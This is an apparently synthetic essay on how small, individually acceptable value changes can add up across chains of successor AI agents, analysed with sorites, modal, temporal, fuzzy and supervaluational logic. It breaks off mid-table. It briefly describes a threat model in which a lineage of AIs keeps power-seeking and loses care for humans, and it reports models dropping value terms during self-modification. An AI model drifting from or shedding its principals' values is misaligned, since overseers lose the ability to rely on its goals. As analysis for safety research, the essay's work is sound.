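# Value drift along chains of successor agents: what fuzzy, supervaluational and metric temporal logics can bound

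## How a chain of acceptable successors can end with unacceptable values

Value drift is a gradual change in what an agent aims at. It can happen within one agent that keeps learning, or along a line of agents in which each builds the next. A *successor chain* is a sequence of agents a_0, a_1, ..., a_n in which each agent builds or turns into the next. The first agent, a_0, is the *founder*, and the *cumulative drift* at any later agent is the difference between that agent's values and the founder's.

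There is an informal argument that such chains preserve their values. No agent wants a successor that works against its aims, so each will build one whose values are close enough to its own. Since this holds for every generation, the lineage keeps its values.

The last step does not follow. The step that could replace it depends on how one understands "close enough", a vague phrase that logicians can handle in several ways. In fuzzy logic, closeness comes in degrees. In supervaluational logic, a vague claim counts as true when it is true under every admissible way of making it precise. Metric temporal logic adds numerical time limits to words like "always" and "eventually", and works well with a numerical distance between agents.

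### Building a successor and staying the same

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call the general problem "robust delegation". An initial agent decides exactly what its much more intelligent successor will look like, and wants that successor to keep reliably serving the initial agent's goals. They compare this to royal succession, or to founders who want their organisation to outlive them and keep its purpose. They see "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares one's goals and making sure one's own goals stay the same over time, so a successor chain can include agents that turn into the next agent rather than build it.

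One version of the problem concerns *tiling agents*, an idea Demski and Garrabrant take from 2013 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. A tiling agent, following its decision rule, approves of building agents very like itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles across a floor. Not every decision rule has this property. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the best few per cent of a trusted range of actions instead of always taking the top one, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that it has no special reason to give the agents it builds the same rule.

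The informal argument would work if the tiling were perfect, because having *exactly* the same values is a transitive relation. If a_1 has exactly the founder's values and a_2 has exactly those of a_1, then a_2 has exactly the founder's values, and so on for any number of generations. But an agent may not be able to specify exactly what it wants, which Demski and Garrabrant count as one of the two main difficulties of delegation. Such an agent can at best check that a successor's values are similar to its own, and similarity is not transitive.

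The essay *Value drift threat models* describes a crude way for a lineage to lose its values. An AI with a thousand separate desires, including care for humans, builds a successor with only some of them. After enough generations, only the desires that every generation passed on remain. The essay predicts that power-seeking and tool-building will survive, because the environment rewards them, and that care for humans will disappear. This scenario is speculative and involves large losses at single steps, which a careful predecessor might notice and refuse. The harder case for the informal argument is a chain in which each generation loses almost nothing.

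Nobody has yet observed a long chain of fully autonomous successors. The AI company Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, while people still set the direction of the research. It described an AI that designs its own successor as possible, but not yet here and not inevitable. Anthropic has also warned that today's rare misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, but this is a concern about the future that no measurements yet support.

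*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) comes closer to measuring drift. In 22 of 54 runs of repeated self-modification, language models dropped at least one of four groups of value words (honesty, helpfulness, safety, uncertainty) that an earlier version of their prompt had contained. But this is a count of keywords. Claude Sonnet once compressed its prompt to eight words, and a prompt that short will lose the vocabulary of helpfulness whether or not the model becomes less helpful. The paper also found some stability. For each of the five models that allowed the comparison, the values in the rewritten prompts stayed closer to those the bare model expressed than to any other model's.

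*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses "intent drift" to mean successive updates that shift an agent's priorities away from its intended goals. It cautions that studies in which a narrow training change alters a model's broader behaviour do not by themselves establish drift across updates. How far real chains drift therefore remains an open empirical question. But a small numerical example is enough to answer the logical question of whether a chain could drift a long way while every step passes inspection.

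### A chain of twenty small steps

Suppose the founder gives a weight of 0.80 to some protected interest, and each successor lowers that weight by 0.02. Generation 20 then gives it 0.40. Let the *value distance* between two agents be the difference between their weights.

| Generation | Weight | Distance from predecessor | Distance from founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
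| 2 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Two agents are close enough when the distance between them is no more than some threshold, but people disagree about the threshold. The strictest put it at 0.03 and the most lenient at 0.10. The meaning of "close enough" doesn't determine which threshold is right. They all agree that a difference of 0.02 is always tolerable and a difference of 0.40 never is, so the founder would have refused to build a_20 directly.

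A single weight drastically simplifies an agent's values. It also hides the problem, raised by Demski and Garrabrant, that optimisation amplifies slight differences between a stated goal and the real one. Two agents whose weights differ by 0.02 might act very differently if both optimise hard enough. The example ignores this problem and assumes the case most favourable to the informal argument, in which everyone correctly measures the values that matter.

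### Closeness does not carry along a chain

"Close enough" is *reflexive* (every agent is close enough to itself) and *symmetric* (if x is close enough to y, then y is close enough to x). Mathematicians call any relation with these two properties a tolerance relation. Some tolerance relations are also transitive, but this one is not. With the threshold at 0.03, a_0 is close enough to a_1 and a_1 is close enough to a_2, but a_0 is not close enough to a_2 because they differ by 0.04.

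An inspector who knows only that each agent in a chain of twenty successors is close enough to the one before can't conclude anything about how close a_20 is to the founder. In the running example, every successor is close enough to its predecessor, but a_20's weight is 0.40 away from the founder's. The same is true of each step in a chain whose weights alternate between 0.80 and 0.78, but there a_20 has exactly the founder's weight.

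This is the non-transitivity argument, and it involves no paradox. It shows a gap in the informal reasoning but does not establish whether any particular chain ends with unacceptable values.

Bad measurement is a separate problem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies an automated gate that accepts or rejects each update an agent proposes to itself. The paper calls a gate *sound* if it accepts only updates with a strictly higher true score. Because "has a strictly higher score than" is transitive, twenty updates through a sound gate would leave an agent with a higher true score than the founder. But the paper proves that, with no limits on what programs may do, no gate that always halts can be sound and also accept every real improvement. Gates in practice use a bounded score instead, and the paper constructs a chain of updates in which the bounded score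 rises at every step while the true score falls. That chain goes wrong because the gate measures the wrong thing. In the running example every measurement is right, but the chain still ends with values the founder would have rejected, because "close enough", unlike "strictly better", allows a small loss at each step.

### The tolerance principle and the sorites

A defender of the informal argument might try to fill the gap with an extra premise. Surely a step so small can't turn an acceptable agent into an unacceptable one. Call this the *tolerance principle*: if one agent is acceptable and the next is close enough to it, the next is acceptable too. With this premise in place the argument becomes valid:

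1. The founder is acceptable.
2. Each later agent in the chain is close enough to the one before it.
3. If one agent is acceptable and the next is close enough to it, the next is acceptable too.
4. Therefore a_20 is acceptable.

From premises 1 and 2, the tolerance principle implies that a_1 is acceptable, then that a_2 is, and after twenty applications that a_20 is. But a_20 is not acceptable. This is a sorites paradox, named after the Greek *soros*, a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. In the heap version, one grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains do not make a heap either.

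None of the premises is easy to give up. Premise 1 only sets the standard, since "acceptable" here means acceptable by the founder's standards. One could dispute it, but then there would be no reason to study how to preserve the founder's values. Premise 2 holds because each step is 0.02, which is below even the strictest threshold of 0.03. Accepting the conclusion would mean accepting an agent with half the founder's concern for the protected interest. If someone does accept that agent, more steps of the same size would bring the weight to zero.

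The remaining premise is the tolerance principle. Rejecting it in classical logic means accepting that somewhere along the chain an acceptable agent has an unacceptable successor, so that a weight of 0.62 is acceptable, say, and 0.60 is not. What the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the line-drawing form of the sorites concludes that there is a last acceptable agent from only the premises that the first agent is acceptable and the last is not. Few people would be willing to say which agent that is. Any particular line looks arbitrary because "acceptable", like other vague terms, seems to go on applying across small differences, a feature the philosopher Crispin Wright called "tolerance".

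The tolerance principle also works in reverse. If a_20 is unacceptable, then so is a_19, and so on back to the founder. By itself, the principle only requires that the first and last agents get the same verdict, whether acceptable or unacceptable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a "forced march" version of the paradox, in which a competent speaker has to classify each item in turn and can find no good place to stop. With heaps the exercise is hypothetical, but a reviewer of successor agents would do something close to it, because someone has to approve or refuse each new generation. A reviewer who approves any agent close enough to the last approved one will approve a_20. This is paradoxical only if the reviewer takes approval to guarantee that an agent is acceptable to the founder, rather than just that it passed the rule.

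Suppose we replace closeness with a transitive relation R that still holds between any two agents that are close enough. R then holds between each agent and its successor, so by transitivity it holds between a_0 and a_20. Closeness is symmetric, so the same reasoning works from a_20 back to a_0. The smallest such relation, the transitive closure of closeness, is an equivalence relation that puts the whole chain into a single class. A transitive version of "has the same values, near enough" must therefore either separate some pair of neighbours that differ by 0.02 or count a_20 as having the founder's values.

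### The same distinction in modal logic

Modal logic makes the difference between the two arguments exact. Its box, □, usually means "necessarily", that is, true in every possible world accessible from this one. Put agents in place of worlds and closeness in place of accessibility. Then □φ is true of an agent when φ holds of every agent close enough to it, and the diamond, ◇φ, is true of an agent when φ holds of at least one agent close enough to it. The properties of closeness correspond to axioms:

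- Axiom T, □φ → φ, corresponds to reflexivity. If φ holds of every agent close to x, it holds of x, because x is close to itself.
- Axiom B, φ → □◇φ, corresponds to symmetry. If φ holds of x, then any agent close to x has x close to it, and so has a nearby agent of which φ holds.
- Axiom 4, □φ → □□φ, corresponds to transitivity, and it fails.

Three agents are enough to show that axiom 4 fails. Suppose a_0, a_1 and a_2 have weights 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76, and the threshold for closeness is 0.03. Let φ be "gives the protected interest a weight of at least 0.77". The agents close to a_0 are a_0 itself and a_1, and φ is true of both, so □φ is true of a_0. But a_2 is close to a_1, and φ is false of a_2, so □φ is false of a_1. Since a_1 is close to a_0, □□φ is false of a_0. With a more lenient threshold, agents further apart give a counterexample. At 0.10, a_0, a_5 and a_10 do so if the minimum weight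 in φ is 0.65.

One can read □φ as "φ, with a margin of one close step". Two boxes give a margin of two steps. The founder can be sure from closeness alone that φ will hold at generation 20 only if φ is true of every agent that twenty close steps can reach, which takes twenty boxes to express. Axiom 4 would let the founder derive all twenty from the first. But adding it to T and B gives S5, in which accessibility is an equivalence relation, and the chain collapses into one class as before.

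With φ for "acceptable", the tolerance principle is φ → □φ, which says that if an agent is acceptable, so is every agent close to it. If that holds of every agent, then φ yields □φ, which yields □□φ, and so on to twenty boxes. The non-transitivity argument shows that axiom 4 fails for properties in general. But the sorites assumes tolerance for acceptability, and this implies the instance of axiom 4 for that property, □φ → □□φ. Rejecting axiom 4 as a general principle therefore does not dissolve the paradox.

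### Generations in order, and two formulas

A successor chain also has an order in time, which, unlike acceptability, is transitive. If a_0 came before a_1 and a_1 before a_2, then a_0 came before a_2. The informal argument may be appealing partly because people confuse the two relations and assume that values are preserved down a lineage just as descent is. Agent a_20 is a descendant of the founder, but its values are 0.40 away from the founder's.

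Temporal logic describes order in time, counted here in generations. It has three basic operators. Xφ is true at a generation when φ is true at the *next* one. Fφ is true when φ is true now or at some later generation ("eventually"). Gφ is true when φ is true now and at every later generation ("always"). The counterpart of axiom 4 holds for G, so if Gφ is true now, it is also true at every later generation.

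Write w for the current agent's weight, Xw for the next agent's weight, and ε for the threshold. Two requirements on a chain are then easy to tell apart:

- **Step formula:** G(|Xw − w| ≤ ε). Always, the next agent is close to this one.
- **Founder formula:** G(|w − c| ≤ ε), with c = 0.80. Always, the current agent is close to the founder.

(In a chain that stops at a_20, the step formula applies up to a_19, the last agent with a successor.)

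The founder formula must include the founder's weight as a constant, c, which stays the same at every generation while w changes. Ordinary temporal logic evaluates a formula at one state at a time, and X, F and G cannot refer to earlier states. At generation 12, the state contains the current weight, 0.56, but not the 0.80 from which the chain began. The step formula needs no such constant because X refers to the next state.

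In practice, c corresponds to a record of the founder's values that no later generation revises. The obvious way to run a chain of updates doesn't require such a record. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which deals with the software that supplies a model's prompts and tools, each adopted successor becomes the reference agent for the next round. The paper also bounds how far the final agent has changed from the first, but that takes a separate result with its own conditions on each adoption.

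Neither formula implies the other. The running example satisfies the step formula and violates the founder formula. With a threshold of 0.10, the reverse is true of a chain that starts at 0.80 and then alternates between 0.88 and 0.72. Every agent is within 0.08 of the founder, but after the first step, neighbours are 0.16 apart.

The operator F gives a compact way to write the failure of the informal argument:

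G(|Xw − w| ≤ ε) ∧ F(|w − c| > ε)

In the running example, each agent is close to its predecessor, but eventually some agent is not close to the founder. This is true at every threshold in the disputed range. At a threshold of 0.03, the first agent too far from the founder is a_2, and at 0.10 it is a_6.

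## Fuzzy logic: closeness as a matter of degree

Any threshold for "close enough" imposes a sharp cutoff on a chain whose weights fall smoothly. A threshold of 0.10 puts the cutoff between a_5 and a_6. Agents a_6 and a_20 then both count as not close enough, even though a_20 is more than three times as far from the founder as a_6.

Fuzzy logicians would drop the sharp line between close and not close. Closeness decreases a little with each generation, so "this agent is close to the founder" should become a little less true. Lotfi Zadeh introduced sets with degrees of membership in 1965 and extended the idea to similarity in 1971. In 1969 Joseph Goguen proposed reasoning about vague terms with a continuous range of truth values instead of just true and false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy motivates this with baldness: if John is balder than Jo, then "John is bald" is truer than "Jo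 is bald". Similarly, "a_3 is close to the founder" is truer than "a_4 is close to the founder", and both are truer than the same claim about a_20.

The view still has defenders. In *These degrees go to eleven*, Cintula, Grimau and colleagues (2022) develop a fuzzy logic that they say solves the sorites and explains comparatives such as "taller", which earlier fuzzy theories had not managed.

### Three versions of "and"

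A fuzzy logic gives every sentence a degree of truth from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true). It computes the degree of a compound sentence from the degrees of its parts. For "and", fuzzy logicians use a *t-norm*, a function that takes two degrees and returns a third. The order and grouping of the inputs make no difference, raising an input never lowers the result, and combining any degree with 1 returns that degree. Many functions meet these conditions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* picks out three (Łukasiewicz, product and minimum) because mathematicians can build every other continuous t-norm from pieces of them.

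The choice of "and" also determines the meaning of "if". The degree of "if A then B" is the largest number that, when combined with the degree of A using that "and", gives no more than the degree of B. Inferring B from A and "if A then B" is therefore safe, because B is always at least as true as the two premises combined.

| Logic | x and y | If x then y, when x is greater than y |
|---|---|---|
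| Łukasiewicz | x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 1 − x + y |
| Product | xy | y/x |
| Minimum (Gödel) | the smaller of x and y | y |

When x is no greater than y, the conditional has degree 1 in all three logics.

Suppose a premise is true to degree 0.9 and an argument uses it twice. Combining 0.9 with itself gives 0.80 in Łukasiewicz logic, 0.81 in product logic and 0.90 in Gödel logic. Repeating a slightly false premise therefore lowers the combined degree of truth in the first two logics but not in Gödel logic. Łukasiewicz and product logic also have a second, weaker "and" that takes the minimum, so users of these logics can choose whether repetition lowers the degree.

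### The sorites with partly true premises

To apply this to the sorites, suppose for simplicity that acceptability falls evenly, by 0.05 per generation, from degree 1 for the founder to degree 0 for a_20. Each agent is close enough to the one before it by everyone's threshold, so the premise that they are close enough has degree 1. For each pair of neighbours, the tolerance principle then reduces to the conditional "if this agent is acceptable, so is the next".

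| Conditional | Degrees of the two agents | Łukasiewicz | Product | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a_0 to a_1 | 1.00, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| a_10 to a_11 | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| a_18 to a_19 | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| a_19 to a_20 | 0.05, 0.00 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Tolerance principle as a whole | | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The last row holds because a "for all" statement in these logics takes the lowest degree among its instances (strictly, their greatest lower bound).

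Łukasiewicz logic gives the most attractive diagnosis. The tolerance principle is 0.95 true, which would explain why people are inclined to accept it, but each use of it loses another 0.05, so after twenty uses the conclusion is wholly false. In general, if n conditionals are each true to degree at least 1 − ε, the conclusion is true to degree at least 1 − nε, or 0 if that is negative. The loss is easy to miss when the tolerance principle appears as a single premise that is used twenty times.

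This result holds even if acceptability falls unevenly. If it goes from 1 to 0 in twenty steps, at least one step must lose 0.05 or more, so the tolerance principle can be at most 0.95 true. In a chain of a thousand steps, it could be as much as 0.999 true.

In product logic, n conditionals of degree at least 1 − ε give a conclusion of degree at least (1 − ε)^n. Vetterlein, in *Vagueness*, points out that Goguen's original method was in effect product logic. Multiplying positive numbers never gives zero, so if a_20 is wholly unacceptable, some conditional has to be wholly false, namely the one that leads to the first agent with degree 0. Product logic can therefore make every conditional nearly true only if a_20 remains acceptable to a substantial degree. If a_20 is acceptable to degree 0.01, at least one conditional has a degree of about 0.79 or less.

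Vetterlein's own version of the sorites shows the same thing with more steps. A leaky teapot loses one drop each second and is nearly full when it holds 48,000 drops. Suppose it were true to degree 1 − 1/48,000 that a nearly full pot is still nearly full one second later. The empty pot would then be nearly full to degree at least 0.37 in product logic, while the guaranteed degree in Łukasiewicz logic would be 0.

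In Gödel logic, a conditional whose consequent is even slightly less true than its antecedent takes the degree of the consequent, so the conditional from a_10 to a_11 has degree 0.45 even though the two agents' degrees differ by only 0.05. The argument fails because many of its premises are not close to true. This removes the contradiction but does not explain why the tolerance principle is appealing.

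Fuzzy logicians disagree about whether to call the argument valid. On one definition, an argument is valid if wholly true premises always give a wholly true conclusion. The sorites is valid by this definition, but it fails because a premise is less than wholly true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Machina suggested in 1976 that a valid argument must have a conclusion at least as true as its least true premise. By that definition the Łukasiewicz version is invalid, since its premises are all true to at least degree 0.95 and its conclusion is true to degree 0.

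Hájek and Novák work out this kind of solution formally for a sorites about small numbers. They add a connective meaning "almost true" to a fuzzy logic, and a fuzzy predicate for "feasible" numbers to ordinary arithmetic. They show that, under an assumption they consider very natural, a fuzzy theory of the sorites is consistent, and they conclude that the sorites is "not paradoxical at all". This result matters because the paradox seemed to threaten consistency, but a founder cannot use it to work out how far the values of a_20 could be from its own.

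### Bounding drift with a similarity degree

To get a bound on drift, one can apply the same functions to values instead of to acceptability. Let s(x, y) be the *similarity degree* of two agents, a number from 0 to 1 that equals 1 when their values are the same. Given a t-norm T, the similarity is *T-transitive* if, for any three agents x, y and z,

T(s(x, y), s(y, z)) ≤ s(x, z).

If x is similar to y and y is similar to z, then x is similar to z to at least the degree T gives by combining those two degrees of similarity. Vetterlein compares this to the triangle inequality for distances.

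The drift bound takes only a few lines to derive. T-transitivity applied to a_0, a_1 and a_2 gives a minimum similarity between a_0 and a_2. Applying it again to a_0, a_2 and a_3 gives a minimum for a_3, and so on along the chain. After n steps, the similarity between founder and latest agent is at least the combination, under T, of all n step similarities. If every step has similarity at least 1 − ε, then s(a_0, a_n) is at least

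- 1 − nε (or 0) for a Łukasiewicz-transitive similarity,
- (1 − ε)^n for a product-transitive similarity,
- 1 − ε for a minimum-transitive similarity.

In the running example, the simplest similarity degree is s = 1 − d, where d is the value distance. Every step then has similarity 0.98, and the actual similarity between the founder and a_20 is 0.60.

| Type of transitivity | Lowest similarity it allows at a_20 | Does s = 1 − d have it? |
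|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0.60 | Yes |
| Product | 0.668 | No |
| Minimum | 0.98 | No |

The Łukasiewicz bound is correct, and the running example attains it exactly, so no better bound can be proved from the step similarities alone. It is a worst-case bound, though. The chain that alternates between 0.80 and 0.78 has the same step similarities, but its a_20 has similarity 1 to the founder.

A founder can also use the bound to work out how small the steps need to be. The most lenient threshold, a distance of 0.10, corresponds to a similarity of 0.90. If each step has a similarity of 0.98, agents are guaranteed to stay at or above 0.90 for five generations. Guaranteeing this for twenty generations would require a similarity of at least 0.995 at every step.

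The product bound is wrong for this similarity degree. It would put a_20's similarity to the founder, a_0, at about 0.668 or higher, but the true figure is 0.60. The bound already fails after two steps, where 0.98 × 0.98 is 0.9604 but the actual similarity between a_0 and a_2 is 0.96, and the discrepancy grows along the chain. A reviewer who multiplied step similarities without checking that the measure was product-transitive would overestimate how similar a_20 is to the founder.

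The measure s = exp(−d) *is* product-transitive, because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Each step then has a similarity of about 0.980, and a_20 has a similarity of exp(−0.40), or about 0.670, which again equals the bound. Both kinds of similarity degree are distances in another form.

With minimum-transitivity, twenty steps of 0.98 would leave a_20 at 0.98 or higher, and twenty thousand steps would give the same bound. The guarantee is this strong only because minimum-transitivity assumes the conclusion. If x and y are similar to degree at least 0.98, and so are y and z, then minimum-transitivity requires the same of x and z. "Similar to degree at least 0.98" is therefore a transitive relation, and the same holds for any other threshold. In the modal version of the argument, a relation of this kind put the whole chain into one class.

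If a similarity degree strictly falls as distance grows, it can't be minimum-transitive on the running example. Agents a_0 and a_2 are further apart than either is from a_1, so they are less similar than either pair of neighbours. Minimum-transitivity requires them to be at least as similar as the less similar of those two pairs. A minimum-transitive measure therefore excludes steady drift by definition, so it can't be used to show that a real chain isn't drifting.

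### "Always" takes the lowest degree

The founder could also try to write the requirement in a fuzzy temporal logic. *Fuzzy Time in LTL* (Frigeri, Pasquale and Spoletini, 2012) describes an older system in which "always φ" has the lowest degree that φ has now or at any later moment. Let φ be "the next agent's values are like this one's", true to degree 1 − d. Then φ has degree 0.98 at every generation, so "always φ" also has degree 0.98, even though the weight on the protected interest reaches zero after forty steps.

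The operator itself does not cause the problem. In the same system, "The current agent's values are always like the founder's" has degree 0.60, because a_20, the agent least similar to the founder, has similarity 0.60. These two sentences are fuzzy versions of the step formula and the founder formula.

Replacing the minimum with a t-norm in which repetition counts captures accumulation. Frigeri and colleagues do this in their system, where "always in the next t instants" combines the degrees at all those instants using the user's chosen t-norm. Over the twenty steps of the running example, "every step is close" then has degree 0.60 with Łukasiewicz, 0.668 with product and 0.98 with minimum. These numbers match the drift bounds because the calculation is the same.

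But this version of "always" counts every change, including changes that cancel out. In the chain that alternates between 0.80 and 0.78, no agent is ever more than 0.02 from the founder, yet Łukasiewicz "always" falls to 0.60 after twenty steps and to 0 after fifty. With the product, repeatedly multiplying by 0.98 also brings the degree toward 0 as the chain grows. A low degree therefore means a lot of total movement, whether or not the chain ended up far from the founder.

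### What Gödel temporal logic can express

*Time and Gödel* (Aguilera, Diéguez and colleagues, 2022) studies a temporal logic in which sentences have degrees between 0 and 1 at each moment. "And", "or" and "if" work as in Gödel logic, so "and" takes the minimum of two degrees. "Next φ" has the degree that φ will have at the next moment. "Eventually φ" has the least upper bound of φ's present and future degrees, and "henceforth φ" has their greatest lower bound.

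The logic is convenient for automatic checking. Aguilera and colleagues prove that deciding whether a formula is valid is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can do it with memory that grows only polynomially with the formula's length. Ordinary temporal logic has the same complexity, so adding degrees doesn't make the problem harder by this measure. This is unusual, since some other combinations of fuzzy and modal logic are undecidable.

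One of their proofs uses a formula that could almost have been designed for value drift:

eventually (p → next p)

A conditional has degree 1 in Gödel logic when its consequent is at least as true as its antecedent. So the whole formula has a degree below 1 only if p becomes less true at every step, forever. If p means "the current agent is acceptable", the formula fails for an endless lineage in which every successor is less acceptable than its predecessor. Such a lineage needs infinitely many moments and infinitely many degrees. Aguilera and colleagues use it to show that some invalid formulas have no finite counterexample.

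Whether the formula falls short of 1 doesn't depend on how much acceptability is lost. It falls short for a lineage with degrees 0.80, 0.40, 0.20 and so on towards zero, and also for one with degrees 0.80, 0.78, 0.77, 0.765 and so on, which never falls below 0.76.

This limitation applies to every formula of the logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gödel logic as "a logic of comparative truth", because whether a formula is wholly true depends only on the order of the degrees. Replacing every degree in a model with its square root leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and keeps the other degrees in the same order, so exactly the same formulas are wholly true before and after. In the running example, the total loss of similarity is at most twenty times the loss at each step, because 0.40 is twenty times 0.02. After taking square roots, each step has a similarity of about 0.990 and a_20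 has a similarity of about 0.775, so the total loss is about 0.225, which is more than twenty times the step loss (about 0.201). A formula that expressed this bound would have to be wholly true before the change but not after, so Gödel temporal logic has no such formula.

Łukasiewicz logic does not have this limitation, because its connectives add and subtract degrees. Its formulas correspond exactly to the continuous piecewise linear functions of degrees with integer coefficients, and the bound 1 − nε is one such function.

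*Gödel–Dummett linear temporal logic* (Aguilera, Diéguez and colleagues, 2023) presents a complete set of axioms and rules for a later version of Gödel temporal logic that can also refer to the past. This version has operators for "yesterday", "since" and "has always been", as well as "until". In one of the paper's examples, a low petrol tank stays low until someone refills it or it runs empty.

Past operators let us compare a later generation with earlier ones without a constant for the founder's weight. The formula "if p was ever true, p is true now" has degree 1 exactly when no earlier agent was more acceptable than the current one, so it would detect even a slow decline since the founder. But it does not measure the size of the decline. Whether the decline is 0.001 or 0.40, the formula's degree is just the current degree of p.

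### "Soon" and "almost always"

The logics of Aguilera and colleagues allow vague sentences but only exact times. Frigeri and colleagues wanted vague times as well, to express requirements such as "all appliances must be available almost always" in a system that manages a building's electricity. Taking the minimum over all moments is too strict, since a single power cut would give the whole week a low score.

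Their solution is a penalty function, which sets how much exceptions lower the degree of truth. Its value is 1 for no exceptions and falls with each further exception until it reaches 0. To evaluate "almost always φ", one leaves out some number of the worst moments, combines the degrees of φ at the rest, and multiplies the result by the function's value for the number left out. The degree of "almost always φ" is the highest result for any number of exceptions. "Soon φ" works similarly. It is like "next φ", but φ can also come true a few moments late, and each moment of delay lowers the degree further.

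Suppose the weight is 0.80 up to a_9 and 0.50 from a_10 on. Let the penalty function give 0.9 for one exception, 0.6 for two and 0 for three or more, and let "and" be the minimum. "Always, the next agent is like this one" has degree 0.70, the degree of the one bad step. "Almost always, the next agent is like this one" has degree 0.90, because the bad step can be left out with a penalty factor of 0.9.

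That leniency is wrong for a successor chain because a loss of values in one generation passes to every later one, whereas a power cut is temporary. The "almost always" operator works better if φ compares each agent with the founder. The eleven agents from a_10 to a_20 then all have a similarity of 0.70, and there are too many of them to leave out, so "almost always" also has degree 0.70.

"Soon" could express a requirement to repair damage: if the weight drops, a successor soon restores it. The result again depends on the choice of "or". With the maximum, full restoration at the next generation gives "soon" degree 1, and full restoration a generation later gives it degree 0.9. Łukasiewicz "or" adds degrees, so if "the weight is restored" is only half true at each of the next two generations, "soon" has degree 0.5 + 0.45, or 0.95. Two half-repairs would count as almost a whole one, even if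 the second generation only kept what the first had achieved.

Frigeri and colleagues concede that their semantics is an arbitrary choice among many possible variants, though they show that their operators relate to each other as one would expect. The user also has to supply the penalty function and has no obvious way to choose between 0.9 and 0.8 for a single exception.

### Where the degrees come from

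The same complaint applies to degrees of truth in general. Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, asks where the number comes from when someone says that a vague sentence is true to degree 0.3. He adds that "true to degree 0.3" is itself precise, so it isn't clear that replacing one vague claim with a continuum of precise ones solves the problem of vagueness. In the running example, acceptability falls evenly, which puts a sharp line right after the founder, the last agent with degree exactly 1. Choosing different degrees could move the line but not remove it.

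A further difficulty is that degrees between 0 and 1 are always comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue and brightness, where there may be no answer as to which is redder. Two successors could differ from the founder in the same way, if one were slightly less honest and the other slightly less kind. (Objections about compound sentences go back to Kit Fine in the 1970s. Smith (2017), in *Undead argument*, says that fuzzy logicians have already rebutted them several times.)

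One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Hyde, is that the degrees are only a formal device, so nobody needs to believe that truth really comes in degrees. Smith has a different reply, fuzzy plurivaluationism, which combines degrees with the idea that a vague term has many acceptable interpretations and no single correct one. Smith's reply helps most with results that hold for every reasonable choice of numbers. If everyone accepts that the founder has degree 1 and a_20 has degree 0, one such result is that the tolerance principle is at most 0.95 true over twenty steps. The claim that a_10 is acceptable to degree 0.5, however, depends on which numbers are chosen.

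Halpern suggests that the degree of a sentence could be the fraction of people who count it as true. He notes that this fits the fuzzy treatment of "not" but doesn't fit the use of the minimum for "and". If half of a group accept A and half accept B, the fraction who accept both could be anywhere from zero to a half, depending on how much the two halves overlap.

The three t-norms correspond to different assumptions about how much the objectors at different steps overlap. Suppose 98% of reviewers pass each of twenty steps. If the objectors are different people every time, 60% pass all twenty, as in Łukasiewicz logic. If they are always the same people, 98% pass all twenty, as with the minimum. If objections are statistically independent, about 67% do, as with the product. But these are votes on single steps, and in the running example every reviewer would pass every step while none would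 accept a_20 as a direct replacement for the founder.

Degrees of similarity are easier to defend than degrees of acceptability, because one can calculate them from the distance between situations. Vetterlein criticises fuzzy logic for "conceptual arbitrariness" and prefers a system in which every sentence is either true or false of a situation, but situations can be more or less similar. One sentence then implies another to degree t if every situation where the first is true has a similarity of at least t to some situation where the second is true. For example, "the weight is 0.80" implies "the weight is 0.78" to degree 0.98. If the similarity is Łukasiewicz-transitive, a chain of twenty such implications shows that "the weight is 0.80" implies "the weight is 0.40" to degree at least 0.60.

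We still have to choose a scale for similarity. The similarity between the founder and a_20 is 0.60 if s = 1 − d and 0.67 if s = exp(−d), and nothing about the agents makes one scale better than the other. The choice doesn't change which agents count as close to the founder, as long as we convert the threshold too. A distance of 0.10 becomes a similarity of 0.90 on the first scale and about 0.905 on the second, and a_6 is the first agent to fall below the threshold on both.

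## Supervaluationism: closeness under every way of making it precise

On any scale of similarity, the choice of threshold still decides which agents count as close to the founder. Supervaluationists do without degrees. They keep all the disputed thresholds and ask which claims about the chain are true under every one of them.

### Truth on every sharpening

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. By the meaning of "bald", a man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair is not, but some men in between are left undecided. A *sharpening*, or *precisification*, is a way of deciding all such cases that respects the word's meaning and leaves the clear cases unchanged. A sentence is *supertrue* if it is true on every sharpening, and *superfalse* if it is false on every one.

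Fine identifies truth with supertruth, so that "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". A sentence that is true on some sharpenings and false on others is neither true nor false, which philosophers call a truth-value gap.

In the running example, the disputed thresholds lie between 0.03 and 0.10. Five of them can represent the whole range, because every other threshold in the range yields the same set of agents close to the founder as one of the five.

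| Agent | Distance from founder | Close at 0.03? | At 0.05? | At 0.07? | At 0.09? | At 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a_1 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a_2 | 0.04 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a_3 | 0.06 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a_4 | 0.08 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
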